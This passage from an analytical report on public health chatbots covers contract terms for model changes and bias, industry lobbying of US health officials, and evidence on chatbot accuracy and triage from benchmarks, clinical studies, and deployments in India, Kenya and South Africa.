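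| After the switch | The agency relies on its own tests and on complaints | The contractor reports a harmful change within seven days of identifying it, with its purpose and known effects |
| Finding the cause | The supplier may decline to help | The agency tests the live system and requests records of which model answered |
| Response | Whatever the contract happens to allow | The government may suspend use at any time |

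With 30 days of access to both models, the agency could put the same 3,000 questions to each. It would expect about three harmful errors from the old model and nine from the new one. That difference would justify a larger test before the switch, though it would not be conclusive. If the models were equally safe and made 12 errors between them, the new one would make nine or more of them about 7% of the time. Clinicians could also check whether the nine errors had something in common.

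The seven-day notice requirement offers limited protection because the period starts only when the contractor identifies the harm. A contractor that never tests its model on questions about vaccines may never identify it. Even a contractor that noticed the harm at once could wait the full week while the chatbot gave 14,000 answers, with about 28 more harmful errors than before.

A contractor may also have no control over the change. When another company retires the underlying model, the contractor only has to tell the agency within five business days and make best efforts to provide access to the successor. Zava gives a recent example. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet on 30 November. A contractor that used all five business days would have left an agency 54 days, enough for thorough testing if the questions and graders were ready.

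A health agency has reason to ask for more than GSA did. It could require the supplier to keep one named version, get the agency's written consent before any change except an urgent security repair, and keep the old version available for a month in case the agency wants to switch back. Suppliers would probably charge for this, since they would be running two models at once.

### Who decides what counts as "unbiased"?

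The "unbiased AI" terms have drawn criticism because a supplier might replace a model if officials dislike its answers. The budget director, Russell Vought, presented M-26-04 as a way to increase trust in AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. Its supporters are reasonably concerned that unelected developers influence what a model tells the public. A government that buys a model for the whole public can fairly insist that the company keep its politics out of it, and disclosure of prompts and bias tests helps the agency check that the company has done so.

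GSA removed most of the "unbiased AI principles" wording from its final clause after objections from Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. But the government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content", and critics worry about who will judge what counts as ideological.

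Corynne McSherry, legal director of the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, told Will (2026, *‘Hallelujah’*) that she wants the government to evaluate models for bias but does not know what that phrase means. She fears that officials could call some content ideological and reject a vendor on those grounds. Quinn Anex-Ries of the advocacy group Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter version left less room for "political weaponization", though an official could still try to coerce a vendor. Hickok (2026), by contrast, objects that M-26-04 lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to weak scrutiny.

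The question about vaccines and autism shows how the two principles can conflict. One kind of bias test compares a model's replies to pairs of prompts that take opposite sides of a political topic. A model that gave equal weight to "vaccines cause autism" and "vaccines do not cause autism" might do well on such a test, but its answer would be false. An official who accepted the CDC's changed page could also argue that the information is contradictory, so the model must acknowledge uncertainty. The supplier could cite the research in response, but the government could suspend the chatbot during the dispute. The clause is too new for anyone to know whether officials will use it this way.

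The terms also bind only the supplier, which risks losing the contract if it adds a political instruction to a system prompt. An official who adds one through the agency's own prompt does not breach the contract.

### Influence before a contract exists

Companies and advocacy groups commented on GSA's clause, and outsiders can trace some of the companies' influence on it. An early draft would have let the government use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose", but GSA dropped that provision from the June draft, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Nvidia then argued in a public comment that obligations should follow the data, and the final clause's obligations apply to subcontractors only if they handle government data.

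Federal health officials and technology companies talked in a less visible place, a workspace on Slack, a group messaging service. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main federal health insurance programmes, manages the workspace, where conversations began in August 2025. KFF Health News reporters reviewed thousands of its messages for an investigation republished in The Gilmer Mirror as *AI, Tech Leaders Are Lobbying Trump Health Officials* (2026).

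In February 2026, a CMS adviser used the workspace to invite companies to a session on chatbots for patients at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates health apps as medical devices. The invitees included Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI, Apple and Google, and at least 35 industry organisations attended. The adviser wrote that the companies could "help FDA shape future guidance". The FDA did not list the session on its public calendar or invite the public. Health department staff also promised companies that a new Medicare library of apps would bring them users. Legal experts told reporters that the workspace resembles a federal advisory panel, which would have to operate in public.

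CMS declined to answer several questions, including some about the workspace's legality, though its officials had mentioned the workspace at industry conferences. In a statement, Amy Gleason, CMS's chief product officer for health technology, called the wider initiative "an open, voluntary technical collaboration" and said it gives Medicare patients better access to their records and to useful digital tools. Fierce Healthcare's *'Faster is better' for AI, HHS' Jim O'Neill says* reported that Gleason had earlier argued that government should set guardrails, build the basic infrastructure and then get out of the way. It also reported that CMS planned chatbots to inform patients about access to care.

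Officials need technical advice from the companies that build these systems, and the investigation does not show that anyone won a chatbot contract through Slack. Influence at this stage is harder to see than a rigged tender, because officials who learn from developers what a "safe" chatbot is may write requirements that those developers already meet. Even a fair competition would then favour them. A smaller company with a better safety record, or patients who wanted a right to human review, would have had no chance to object. CMS could get the same advice at announced meetings, publish what each company submitted, and give patients and rival suppliers time to reply before anyone drafts a tender.

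## How accurate are the answers, and do people get the right help?

Suppliers that bid for a government health chatbot may quote high accuracy scores. Some scores come from multiple-choice exam questions. A few come from sick people describing their own symptoms, which is a much harder test. To interpret a score, an agency has to know who wrote the questions and what counted as a right answer.

### Do models know the official guidance?

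The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) publishes guidance on infections, chemicals, hot weather and other threats to health. Its researchers built a test called PubHealthBench to find out how much of this guidance language models know. *Healthy LLMs?* (Harris, Grayson and colleagues, 2025) describes the largely automated process. Software split the documents into sections and set aside those that made no recommendation. A language model, Llama 3.3, then wrote two questions about each remaining section, with one right answer and six wrong ones per question. Further checks and filtering left 8,090 questions from 687 documents.

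The researchers tested 24 models, none of which could search the web or open the guidance. For comparison, five people who were not public health specialists answered 600 questions with a search engine but no AI tools, spending up to about two minutes on each. The researchers also removed the answer options from 760 questions and asked the models to reply in their own words, as a chatbot would. The table shows some models' scores on those 760 questions with and without the answer options.

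| | Multiple choice | Free answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 | 93% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 71% |
| o1 | 92% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 19% |
| People with a search engine (600 questions) | 88% | Not tested |

No model scored higher than o1's 74% when answering without multiple-choice options. People might also have scored lower without the options. *Healthier LLMs* (Feldman, Harris and colleagues, 2026) cites research on another set of questions, in which removing the options cut accuracy by 39.4% for models and 22.3% for humans. In the same research, models did slightly better than chance even with the question hidden, so the wording of the options must hint at the answer.

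Experts reviewed 800 of the questions and judged about 5.5% ambiguous or invalid, usually because one of the "wrong" options was as good as the "right" one. Even a perfect model would have to guess between the two, so the researchers put the highest achievable score at about 97%. Refusals also counted as wrong answers. GPT-4o got 81% of the reviewed multiple-choice questions right, but 92% of those it answered.

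Another language model, GPT-4o mini, marked the free-form answers. It gave each one a single verdict on whether it was consistent with the question, the official answer and six related passages of guidance. Three other judge models largely agreed with it. Most failed answers left out or contradicted part of the guidance, and o1's problems were often about when to do something. Such an error could matter a great deal to a parent facing the 12-hour limit for the hepatitis B vaccine.

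Models did best on guidance written for the general public, where o1 scored 86% on free-form answers. This is somewhat reassuring, because a public chatbot would mostly use this guidance.

The models in this test are now old. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) gave PubHealthBench's multiple-choice questions to 61 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The average score was 83%, even though many of the models were small. No other test in that part of the *Medmarks* collection had a higher average, and the same models averaged about 24% on an exam of specialist medical reasoning. The multiple-choice version of PubHealthBench is therefore too easy to distinguish between the best models. Warner and colleagues did not repeat the free-answer version.

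### What changes when the model can read the guidance?

Most government chatbots retrieve relevant text before answering, so testing models from memory understates what these chatbots can do. Feldman and colleagues, also at UKHSA, repeated the multiple-choice test after giving 11 models passages retrieved from the guidance. Ten of them scored between 96% and 99.5%. The score for Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough for an agency to run on its own computers, rose from 80% to 98%. A health authority may therefore gain more from improving its search than from paying for a bigger model.

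The top scores exceed the supposed 97% ceiling, presumably because a model that has the passage can tell which of two defensible options the question-writer had in mind. The best retrieval set-up, which combined matching by meaning with matching by keywords, had the right passage among its first five results 97% of the time. But the test makes retrieval easier than it would be with real users, because a model wrote each question from the passage that the software had to find. A worried parent's half-finished message might share few words with the official page.

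Free-form answers again revealed more problems. An automated judge marked them on four criteria. Apart from the smallest model, most models gave complete and clear answers about 88% to 97% of the time. Faithfulness meant adding nothing beyond the official passage, and even the best model managed this in only 64% of its answers. This criterion is strict, because the judge was given one passage and failed replies that included correct advice from another official page. Extra advice can still confuse people. For example, a parent who asks about the first dose of a vaccine could be given the interval for an adult course and think it applies.

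The researchers also checked whether the judge could be trusted. Two experts graded the same 100 answers, and the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two graders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

| Criterion | The two experts | Judge and first expert | Judge and second expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faithfulness | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
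| Completeness | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Factual consistency | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Clarity | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

The automated judge did barely better than chance at assessing whether an answer stated the guidance correctly, and the experts agreed with each other only moderately. An agency that runs hundreds of test questions every night will need automated marking, but this result suggests it should first compare the marks with clinicians' grades. It should do this separately for each criterion, because a judge that is good at spotting omissions may still miss a wrong dose.

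All the questions had an answer somewhere in the official guidance, so the test couldn't show whether a model would indicate when the guidance doesn't cover a question.

### Questions about public services

People also ask government chatbots whether they qualify for help and how to apply for it. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, and researchers from NASA and several universities built a test of such questions called CitizenQuery-UK. They took 2,781 pages from GOV.UK and had a language model write 22,066 questions and answers from them (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026, *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*). Each question has an invented asker with a stated age, education, income and level of digital skill, and the researchers based the phrasing on real posts from online forums. The subjects range from benefits to childcare, so health is only part of the test.

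Each reply gets a score from 0 to 1 rather than a pass or fail. Software breaks the official answer and the model's reply into separate claims, and a judge decides which of the reply's claims the official answer supports. Precision *P* is the share of the reply's claims that are supported. Recall *R* is the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims in the official answer, capped at 1. The score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

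Suppose the official answer contains four facts. A reply that makes eight claims, four of them supported, has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. A reply that makes only two claims, both supported, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. Both replies score 0.67. Equal scores may be fair for a question about car tax, but not for one about a medicine if the short reply omits a warning.

The 11 models averaged between 0.75 and 0.87 without access to GOV.UK. Half of ChatGPT 5.2's replies scored about 0.96 or higher, but some were so poor that its average was only 0.81. No model refused to answer more than 1.4% of the time, so a person who got a poor reply would rarely have had any warning. The replies were also far too long. Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had the best average, made nearly 17 more claims per reply than the official answer did. Showing the models a few short answers to imitate made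 six of them briefer, but five of those six also became less accurate.

Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.84 on CitizenQuery-UK, although only 19% of its free-text answers on PubHealthBench passed. The two tests cover different subjects and mark answers differently. A reply that contradicts the guidance on one point fails on PubHealthBench, but on CitizenQuery-UK it still earns credit for everything else. Llama 3.1 8B was also the judge in CitizenQuery-UK, so it marked its own answers, which the researchers acknowledge may have raised its score. An agency describing this model could cite either figure without making a false statement.

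### Prompts designed to cause errors

The audit of five consumer chatbots in *BMJ Open*, which rated 49.6% of answers problematic, used questions intended to draw out bad advice. Such a question might ask which herbal remedies work better than chemotherapy, so a chatbot has to reject the premise to answer safely.

That makes the 49.6% a poor estimate of how often ordinary users get a bad answer. If a chatbot gives problematic answers to 50% of misleading questions and 2% of ordinary ones, its everyday rate is about 2.5% when 1% of real questions are misleading, and 11.6% when 20% are. The audit measured only the rate for misleading questions, so nobody can calculate the everyday rate from it. The everyday rate may not be low, because people who have read false claims online do ask questions that assume them. A chatbot's operator could find out how often this happens by examining a sample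 of its conversations.

Audits like this are better at revealing which kinds of error occur. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an article in *eClinicalMedicine*, describes failures that another study found in four major chatbots. One reply on miscarriage left out emergency precautions, and another recommended water for infants. The chatbots also suggested, without considering the patient's history, that heartburn was probably harmless. An agency can turn each of these failures into a permanent test question for its own chatbot. Gounder's 37 questions to America.gov are useful in the same way.

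### Can a chatbot recognise an emergency?

Many people consult a chatbot before deciding whether to see a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026), which proposes a test of chatbot triage, cites a KFF poll in which 32% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to seek care.

The paper cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product. They gave it short written descriptions of patients whose correct level of care was already known. It recommended care that was too slow for 51.6% of the clear emergencies, and more care than necessary for 64.8% of the patients who could have stayed at home. As with any triage cut-off, more caution would mean fewer emergencies with delayed care but more patients sent for care they don't need.

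Researchers disagree about how well triage tests reflect real conversations. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports, from experiments with a bank of vignettes and rewritten versions of them, that measured failures depend on the test's format as well as the model's capability. A test that requires an immediate verdict penalises a model that would have asked a question first. *CARE-Bench* notes that the best reply to a vague message may be a few targeted questions with a brief safety warning.

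This criticism is fair, but it applies to a government chatbot only if the chatbot asks the questions and the user answers them. A man with chest pain who types one line and puts his phone away gets much the same service as in the version of the test where the chatbot had to give an immediate verdict.

### When people describe their own symptoms

Written test cases, or vignettes, set out in order everything a doctor would want to know, but members of the public leave things out. Bean and colleagues at Oxford measured the difference this makes. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) reports that diagnostic accuracy in the Oxford study was 94.5% when the AI received the written cases directly and 34.5% when lay people had to convey them. It attributes most of the drop to incomplete or inaccurate information from the users. A model's score on written cases is therefore a poor guide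 to how the public will fare with it, though the drop doesn't in itself show that people are worse off with a chatbot than without one.

Breda and colleagues, who work at Google, tested whether better questioning could recover some of the lost information. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 Fitbit app users discussed their symptoms with one of five randomly assigned chatbot designs. The basic version, built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, let the user lead the conversation. Two others worked through the questions medical students learn to ask, such as when the pain started and what makes it worse. The last two chose their own questions but had to keep asking for several turns.

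The four versions that interviewed the user were on average about 28% more accurate than the basic one. The list of five possible diagnoses included the right one in 78% of cases with the standard medical questions and 72% with freely chosen questions. That difference could easily be due to chance. Most consumer chatbots let the user lead, as the basic version did. A health authority could probably improve its own chatbot's performance by instructing it to ask questions first, without buying a different model.

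The AI's lists were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations, but the doctors could not examine the patient or ask further questions, as they would in normal practice.

A more serious problem with the accuracy figures is that the researchers could check the AI's answers only for the 1,228 participants (9%) who reported a diagnosis from a health professional. If the chatbot wrongly reassured someone who then stayed at home, that person would have had no diagnosis to report, and the error would not have counted. Everyone in the study also used some version of the chatbot, so the results can't show how people would have managed with a search engine or a telephone line.

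### The Boston study

In October 2026, *The Lancet* published a study of patients who used AMIE, a Google chatbot, before seeing a doctor (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*). The chatbot took each patient's history and then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment, up to five days later. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the paper, reports that 100 patients of a clinic at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston completed a conversation, and 98 of them went on to their appointment.

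A doctor watched every conversation live and had instructions to stop it if the patient was in danger, was distressed by the chatbot or asked to end it, or if the doctor saw a potential for clinical harm. No doctor had to stop a conversation, but doctors added something on three occasions. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, one explained when to seek urgent care, and one corrected AMIE for treating a past operation as upcoming. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors corrected or added to up to six conversations.

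Eight weeks later, three doctors established each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. It was AMIE's first suggestion in 56% of cases, among its first three in 75% and somewhere on its list in 90%. Reviewers who did not know the source of each plan rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly as those of the patients' own clinicians, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and better value. The two sets of plans were not fully independent, because the clinicians had received AMIE's conversation before the visit. In survey responses, clinicians who had read it said in 57% of cases that it had definitely or probably changed what they did.

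These are good results for a tool that prepares patients for a visit. Hits Radio's headline *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* overstates them. The patients' situation differed from that of people using a national triage service, and the differences all made the chatbot safer to use.

| | Boston study | National triage chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergencies | Clinic staff had already ruled them out | Arrive without warning |
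| Next step | Every patient had an appointment | The chatbot may decide who gets one |
| Users | English-speaking adults, with no known pregnancy or mental health complaint | Anyone |
| Device | Laptop or desktop computer | Often a phone |
| Supervision | A doctor watched, then corrected errors in a debrief | Nobody can watch every conversation live |

Even for patients like these, the true rate of safety stops could still be almost 3 in 100, although none occurred in the study's 100 conversations. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the appointments went better than they would have without AMIE. After 50 conversations, the researchers switched the chatbot from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become slow. They expected little loss of quality, but the published accuracy is an average over the two models.

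Neither this study nor Breda and colleagues' used a model from late 2026. A current model would probably do better on diagnosis, but it is harder to predict whether it would also get more information from a frightened or hurried user. The independent evaluation of AI triage in the NHS is still under way.

### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies disappears once their designs are side by side.

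| Test | Who supplied the words | What counted as success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PubHealthBench, multiple choice | A model, working from a guidance page | Picking the official answer out of seven |
| PubHealthBench, free answers | The same | A judge found the reply consistent with the guidance |
| CitizenQuery-UK | A model imitating members of the public | The reply's claims matched the official answer |
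| *BMJ Open* audit | Researchers trying to provoke errors | Researchers did not rate the reply problematic |
| ChatGPT Health vignettes | Researchers describing invented patients | The right level of urgency |
| Breda and colleagues | People with symptoms | The diagnosis was in a list of five |
| Boston study | Patients with an appointment | No safety stop; the diagnosis was on the list |

ChatGPT Health gave the wrong level of urgency for half of the emergencies, while the Boston doctors never had to stop AMIE. These results are compatible because the Boston clinic had sent emergencies elsewhere before the study began. The gap between Bean's 34.5% and the 72% to 78% in the Fitbit study is harder to explain. Better questioning may account for part of it, but a list of five diagnoses is also more likely to include the right one than a single diagnosis is to be correct. Such a list is of limited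 use to someone deciding whether to go to a pharmacy or call an ambulance.

The studies agree that models contain a great deal of medical knowledge and official guidance, and that much of it can fail to reach the patient. This matters for spending, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 80% of users give the chatbot the facts it needs, it gives the right advice 95% of the time, and 70% of people follow that advice. If all three steps have to succeed, about 53% of users get the right help. A better model that is right 99% of the time raises this to 55%. With the original model, better questions that get the facts from 95% of users raise it to 63%. Real failures will not be this independent, but an agency that measures only the accuracy of the advice won't know at which step users fail to get the right help.

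### What nobody has measured

None of these studies compared the later health of people who used a chatbot with that of similar people who did not. The Boston researchers read their patients' records to find the diagnosis, but without a comparison group they could not have attributed a recovery to AMIE. A chatbot could give excellent answers and still do no good if its users would have seen a doctor just as soon without it, and one with mediocre answers could do good if it persuaded more people with chest pain to call an ambulance.

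Studies this size can't reliably detect rare but serious harm. If 1 conversation in 10,000 ended in serious injury, the Fitbit study's 13,917 conversations would have had a 75% chance of including at least one such case. But doctors reviewed only 517 of them, which would have had about a 5% chance of including one. At the same rate, about 20 of the NHS triage tool's first 200,000 patients would be seriously injured after one conversation each.

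The studies also provide little evidence about who gets worse answers. PubHealthBench and CitizenQuery-UK are in English. CitizenQuery-UK records each imaginary asker's income and education, but its main results combine all the askers, and an invented persona can't show how a person with little schooling would read the reply. The Fitbit study recruited people through an app for wearable devices. Accuracy was similar in a second sample from the general American public (73%, against 78% for the Fitbit users on the same automated marking). This is encouraging, but the 73% is also an average across the whole sample.

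In Boston, at most 14 of the 98 patients spoke a language other than English at home, and that number includes people who skipped the survey. The supervising doctors noticed that older patients often needed much longer, partly because they typed slowly. Nobody tested AMIE with a screen reader, or with patients whose disability makes typing impossible. Those patients may also have the most trouble using a phone line or reaching a clinic, so a health authority would need to deliberately recruit them for testing before claiming that its chatbot works for them.

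## What changes where clinicians are few and languages many?

Every patient in the Boston study had a doctor's appointment within days. *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* (Vatsa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 40% of pregnant women in Kenya do not get the four antenatal visits that national guidelines recommend. It also cites studies from poorer countries showing that visits often last less than five minutes. Where care is this limited, a chatbot's advice may be the only advice a woman gets in a given week.

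### Three launches in India

Three Indian public bodies opened health chatbots on WhatsApp within seven weeks of each other in 2026.

| | Ayushman Sarathi | Nalam | Vaidya AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run by | National Health Authority | Tamil Nadu's health department | Mumbai's municipal corporation, with the company Fractal Analytics |
| Launch | 29 June | July, as a pilot in 22 districts | 14 August, as a three-month pilot |
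| Main use | Cards, eligibility and grievances for the PM-JAY insurance scheme | Outpatient registration and appointments | Finding clinics and health schemes |
| How it replies | Mainly menus and links | Described as AI, no model named | Described as AI, no model named |

Ayushman Sarathi has the largest potential audience. PM-JAY covers the poorest 40% of families and everyone aged 70 or over, and the government had issued more than 455 million cards by August 2026, according to its press office, PIB. Within the chat window, the chatbot can find a hospital, show a patient's treatment history and collect feedback after a hospital stay, according to Outlook Money's *PM-JAY Services Now On WhatsApp*. But in the step-by-step guide in Outlook Money's *Ayushman Bharat Yojana*, a user who wants a card sends "Hi", picks from a menu and gets a link to the web portal or app, where she logs in with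 her phone number and her details from Aadhaar, India's national identity system. A menu like this can't invent medical advice, so the bigger danger is probably fraud. A fake account could copy the menu and collect Aadhaar details, and the guide warns people to use only the official number.

Nalam, Tamil Nadu's WhatsApp healthcare assistant, lets patients skip the registration queue at government hospitals. The state's health minister said patients don't need Aadhaar to use it (Prakash, 2026, *Tamil Nadu Launches Nalam AI, WhatsApp Healthcare Assistant*). The Pioneer's *CM launches WhatsApp Chatbot for TN hospitals* (2026) calls it an "AI WhatsApp chatbot", though menus could handle a booking without AI.

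Vaidya AI has a wider and vaguer purpose. Srivastava (2026) reports in *Mumbai* that it directs residents to facilities according to the treatment they need, works in several languages and offers help at the "preliminary treatment stage". If that help means assessing symptoms, Vaidya AI is a triage tool and needs much more testing than a clinic finder. The corporation and Fractal work under a memorandum of understanding, so Mumbai's control over the system depends on its terms. A three-month pilot would have ended in mid-November.

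### MomConnect and PROMPTS

South Africa's national health department has run MomConnect since August 2014. A nurse confirms the pregnancy, the woman registers by phone, and she receives one to three free text messages a week until her child is a year old, according to *Appropriation of mHealth Interventions for Maternal Health Care in Sub-Saharan Africa*. She can also rate the service and send complaints to her district, according to *A Stakeholder-Centered mHealth Implementation Inquiry Within the Digital Health Innovation Ecosystem*. MomConnect also has a helpdesk, and the department designed the system to serve as a national registry of pregnancies as well (*Self-enrolment antenatal health promotion data*).

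In 2017, over 60% of women attending public antenatal clinics signed up, and about 80% of the intended messages were sent successfully, according to *Digital health in South Africa*. In the Western Cape, registration was associated with fewer stillbirths and other bad outcomes, but this doesn't establish that it caused the difference. Women who reach a clinic and complete the registration may already be healthier or better supported than those who don't.

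Jacaranda Health, a Nairobi nonprofit, runs Kenya's PROMPTS service but depends on public clinics in 24 counties to enrol women. The service began with automatic appointment reminders, but women unexpectedly replied with questions (NPR, *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?*, 2026). They now send 15,000 questions a day. The text messages are free and work on basic phones, and the service handles English, Swahili and Sheng, a Nairobi mixture of the two. Jacaranda has also built versions in Twi and Hausa, and says it had reached 4.4 million mothers in four countries by November 2026 (Williams, *How one SMS service keeps AI working for 4.4 million mothers*, 2026).

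A language model based on Google's Gemma answers common questions, according to Jacaranda Health's *PROMPTS*. The system flags about 7% of messages as possibly urgent and sends them to a nurse. Jacaranda employs 18 nurses to staff the helpdesk around the clock. If these figures all describe the same service, about 1,050 flagged messages arrive each day and, with ordinary shifts, about four nurses are on duty at once. Each nurse would have about six minutes per flagged message, and the nurses also audit the automated answers. Javaid Iqbal Sofi, an AI policy researcher at Virginia Tech, asked NPR whether anyone would catch an urgent message that the system had classified as routine. If even 1 in 1,000 of the unflagged messages were urgent, the system would miss about 14 urgent messages a day.

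The evidence for PROMPTS is unusually good. Vatsa and colleagues followed 6,139 pregnant women from 40 Kenyan health facilities in 2021 and 2022. They randomly chose half the facilities to offer PROMPTS, then surveyed the women by phone and combined their answers into six indices.

| Index | Effect, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- |
| Knowledge | 0.08 |
| Preparation for birth | 0.08 |
| Routine care | 0.07 |
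| Care of the newborn | 0.09 |
| Content of care after birth | 0.06 |
| Seeking care for danger signs | Not significant |

These effects are small, but the platform cost only 74 US cents per woman enrolled, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of a Digital Health Platform on Maternal and Newborn Care*. The share of women who got the recommended number of postnatal visits rose by 17% in relative terms. The trial found no effect on danger signs, which is more worrying because a woman who is bleeding has the most to gain from reaching a hospital quickly. It may have been too small to detect a benefit there (the confidence interval ran from −0.01 to 0.08), and it could not measure deaths or illness. The trial ended before Google released Gemma. It also tested reminders, messages and the helpdesk together, so it doesn't show what the answers to questions contributed.

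Jacaranda has since found faults that a test of the model alone would have missed. In Ghana, replies slowed from under 2 seconds to 45 over a month, while the outage monitors showed nothing wrong. Software kept retrying the records of women with no recorded pregnancy status, about 5% of the 27,000 enrolled there. In 2024, staff noticed that a few mothers had each sent over 100 questions in six months, often repeating the same one while they waited for a human. Jacaranda retrained the model to answer questions on more topics itself. Williams reports that waiting times fell, but not whether the new answers were as accurate as the helpdesk's.

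### A chatbot for health workers

India has nearly a million ASHAs, community health workers who start with three or four weeks of training. In *ASHABot*, Ramjee, Meena and colleagues (2024) tested a chatbot that answers ASHAs' questions in Hindi. The non-governmental organisation Khushi Baby and Microsoft Research built it on GPT-4 and government handbooks, and ran it on WhatsApp with official permission. Before launch, two doctors rated its answers 94% and 85% accurate. Then 20 ASHAs in Rajasthan used it for 107 days. They typed only 251 of their 1,761 messages. The rest were voice recordings or taps on questions the chatbot suggested.

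When ASHABot could not answer a question, it forwarded it to the nurse-midwives who supervise ASHAs, and at least three had to agree on the answer. It forwarded 264 questions and got an agreed answer to 19, after 59 hours on average. By then the ASHAs had usually looked elsewhere. The midwives received no pay for the extra work, and some feared that colleagues would judge their replies. A health authority that relies on busy staff to answer what its chatbot cannot should expect similar problems.

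The ASHAs trusted the chatbot a great deal, partly because its welcome messages named the state health ministry. "Whatever the government says is correct," one told the researchers. Some said they would believe it over their own supervisor. One ASHA had given two babies each other's vaccines by mistake. The chatbot told her that they could have the missed doses the next month, and she felt she no longer needed to keep visiting their homes. The study did not measure any effect on patients.

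### Languages, shared phones and outside companies

Where official guidance doesn't exist in the user's language, the chatbot's translation becomes the official advice, although no official has approved it. Speech recognition adds more errors. ASHABot's software once transcribed a question about a newborn's slow breathing as one about a slow mother-in-law, because the Hindi words sound alike. The chatbot guessed the intended meaning. But when the software turned BCG, the tuberculosis vaccine, into "BCC", a midwife ignored the question because she thought it concerned a vaccine she didn't know. Inconsistencies between the approved documents, for example on doses, caused three of the nine inaccurate answers in the pilot.

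India's National Health Authority has agreed to use translation and speech tools from BHASHINI, the Indian government's language technology service, according to AI Spectrum India. Better tools would help, but someone still has to check the medical content in each language, and a district may lack clinicians who speak its less common languages.

**Shared phones.** MomConnect lets a woman without a phone receive her messages on an acquaintance's phone, which reveals to the acquaintance that she is pregnant. Deleting conversations from a ministry's servers doesn't stop a husband or neighbour from reading them on the screen. A service can reduce the risk by keeping sensitive details out of messages the woman didn't request, and by asking whether she is alone before discussing violence or HIV. Two women who share a number may also need separate records, or the chatbot could apply one woman's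 history to the other.

All three Indian launches and ASHABot depend on WhatsApp, which Meta owns. People already know how to use it, but a health ministry can't fix a WhatsApp outage or stop Meta from changing its terms. Text messages avoid Meta but depend on phone networks. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes an assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar's government facilities that runs on the device itself. It can work without a connection, but withdrawn guidance could stay on a device until someone updates it.

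Donors have their own priorities. Google's charitable arm gave Jacaranda $1.4 million for work on generative AI, according to The Standard's *Jacaranda to roll out AI-driven initiatives to improve healthcare systems*. Money for AI can't pay for midwives, even if a county needs them more. The grant doesn't show that the donor influenced Jacaranda's choice of a Google model. A government also has to plan for the end of a grant. Keeping PROMPTS going would cost about $1.75 million a year, based on the $2.50 per mother that Williams cites and the roughly 700,000 users a year that NPR reports.

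### Is a higher error rate acceptable where care is scarce?

The argument from expected benefit compares the chatbot with what people have now. Suppose a share *r* of people currently get right advice, a share *w* get wrong advice and the rest get none. Suppose also that one wrong answer does as much harm as *h* right answers do good. A chatbot that answers everyone, with error rate *e*, then improves on the present if 1 − *e* − *he* > *r* − *hw*, or equivalently if *e* < (1 − *r* + *hw*)/(1 + *h*). The table applies this formula to two invented districts.

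| | Well-staffed district | District with few clinicians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right advice now | 90% | 30% |
| Wrong advice now | 5% | 10% |
| No advice now | 5% | 60% |
| Highest tolerable error rate if *h* = 5 | 5.8% | 20% |
| Highest tolerable error rate if *h* = 20 | 5.2% | 12.9% |

On these figures, applying the well-staffed district's limit everywhere would deny the other district a chatbot that does more good than harm. Existing advice may also be worse than officials assume. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), raters scored five language models above local clinicians on all 11 measures of answer quality, at less than a five-hundredth of the cost per response. Four of the models did slightly worse in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language, but still beat the clinicians, while the fifth produced unusable text in that language.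 The raters did not assess what happened to patients.

Scarcity alone does not justify a high error rate, though. If nobody in the second district now gave wrong advice and 70% of people got no advice, the limit at *h* = 20 would fall to 3.3%, lower than in the well-staffed district. When mistakes are very harmful, no advice can be safer than a chatbot that is often wrong. ASHAs trusted an official-looking service, which probably raises *h* because people are more likely to act on its mistakes.

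The equal-rights objection to this calculation is that a woman in a remote village has the same claim to sound medical advice as a woman in the capital. The calculation assumes a fixed shortage of clinicians, although governments decide how many to train and pay. A chatbot that partly fills the gap could make it easier to leave posts empty. As in triage, a good average can hide a group that fares badly. A service may also miss some people altogether. *Exploring the implementation of an SMS-based digital health tool* reports that some groups in Nairobi's informal settlements were less likely to enrol in PROMPTS.

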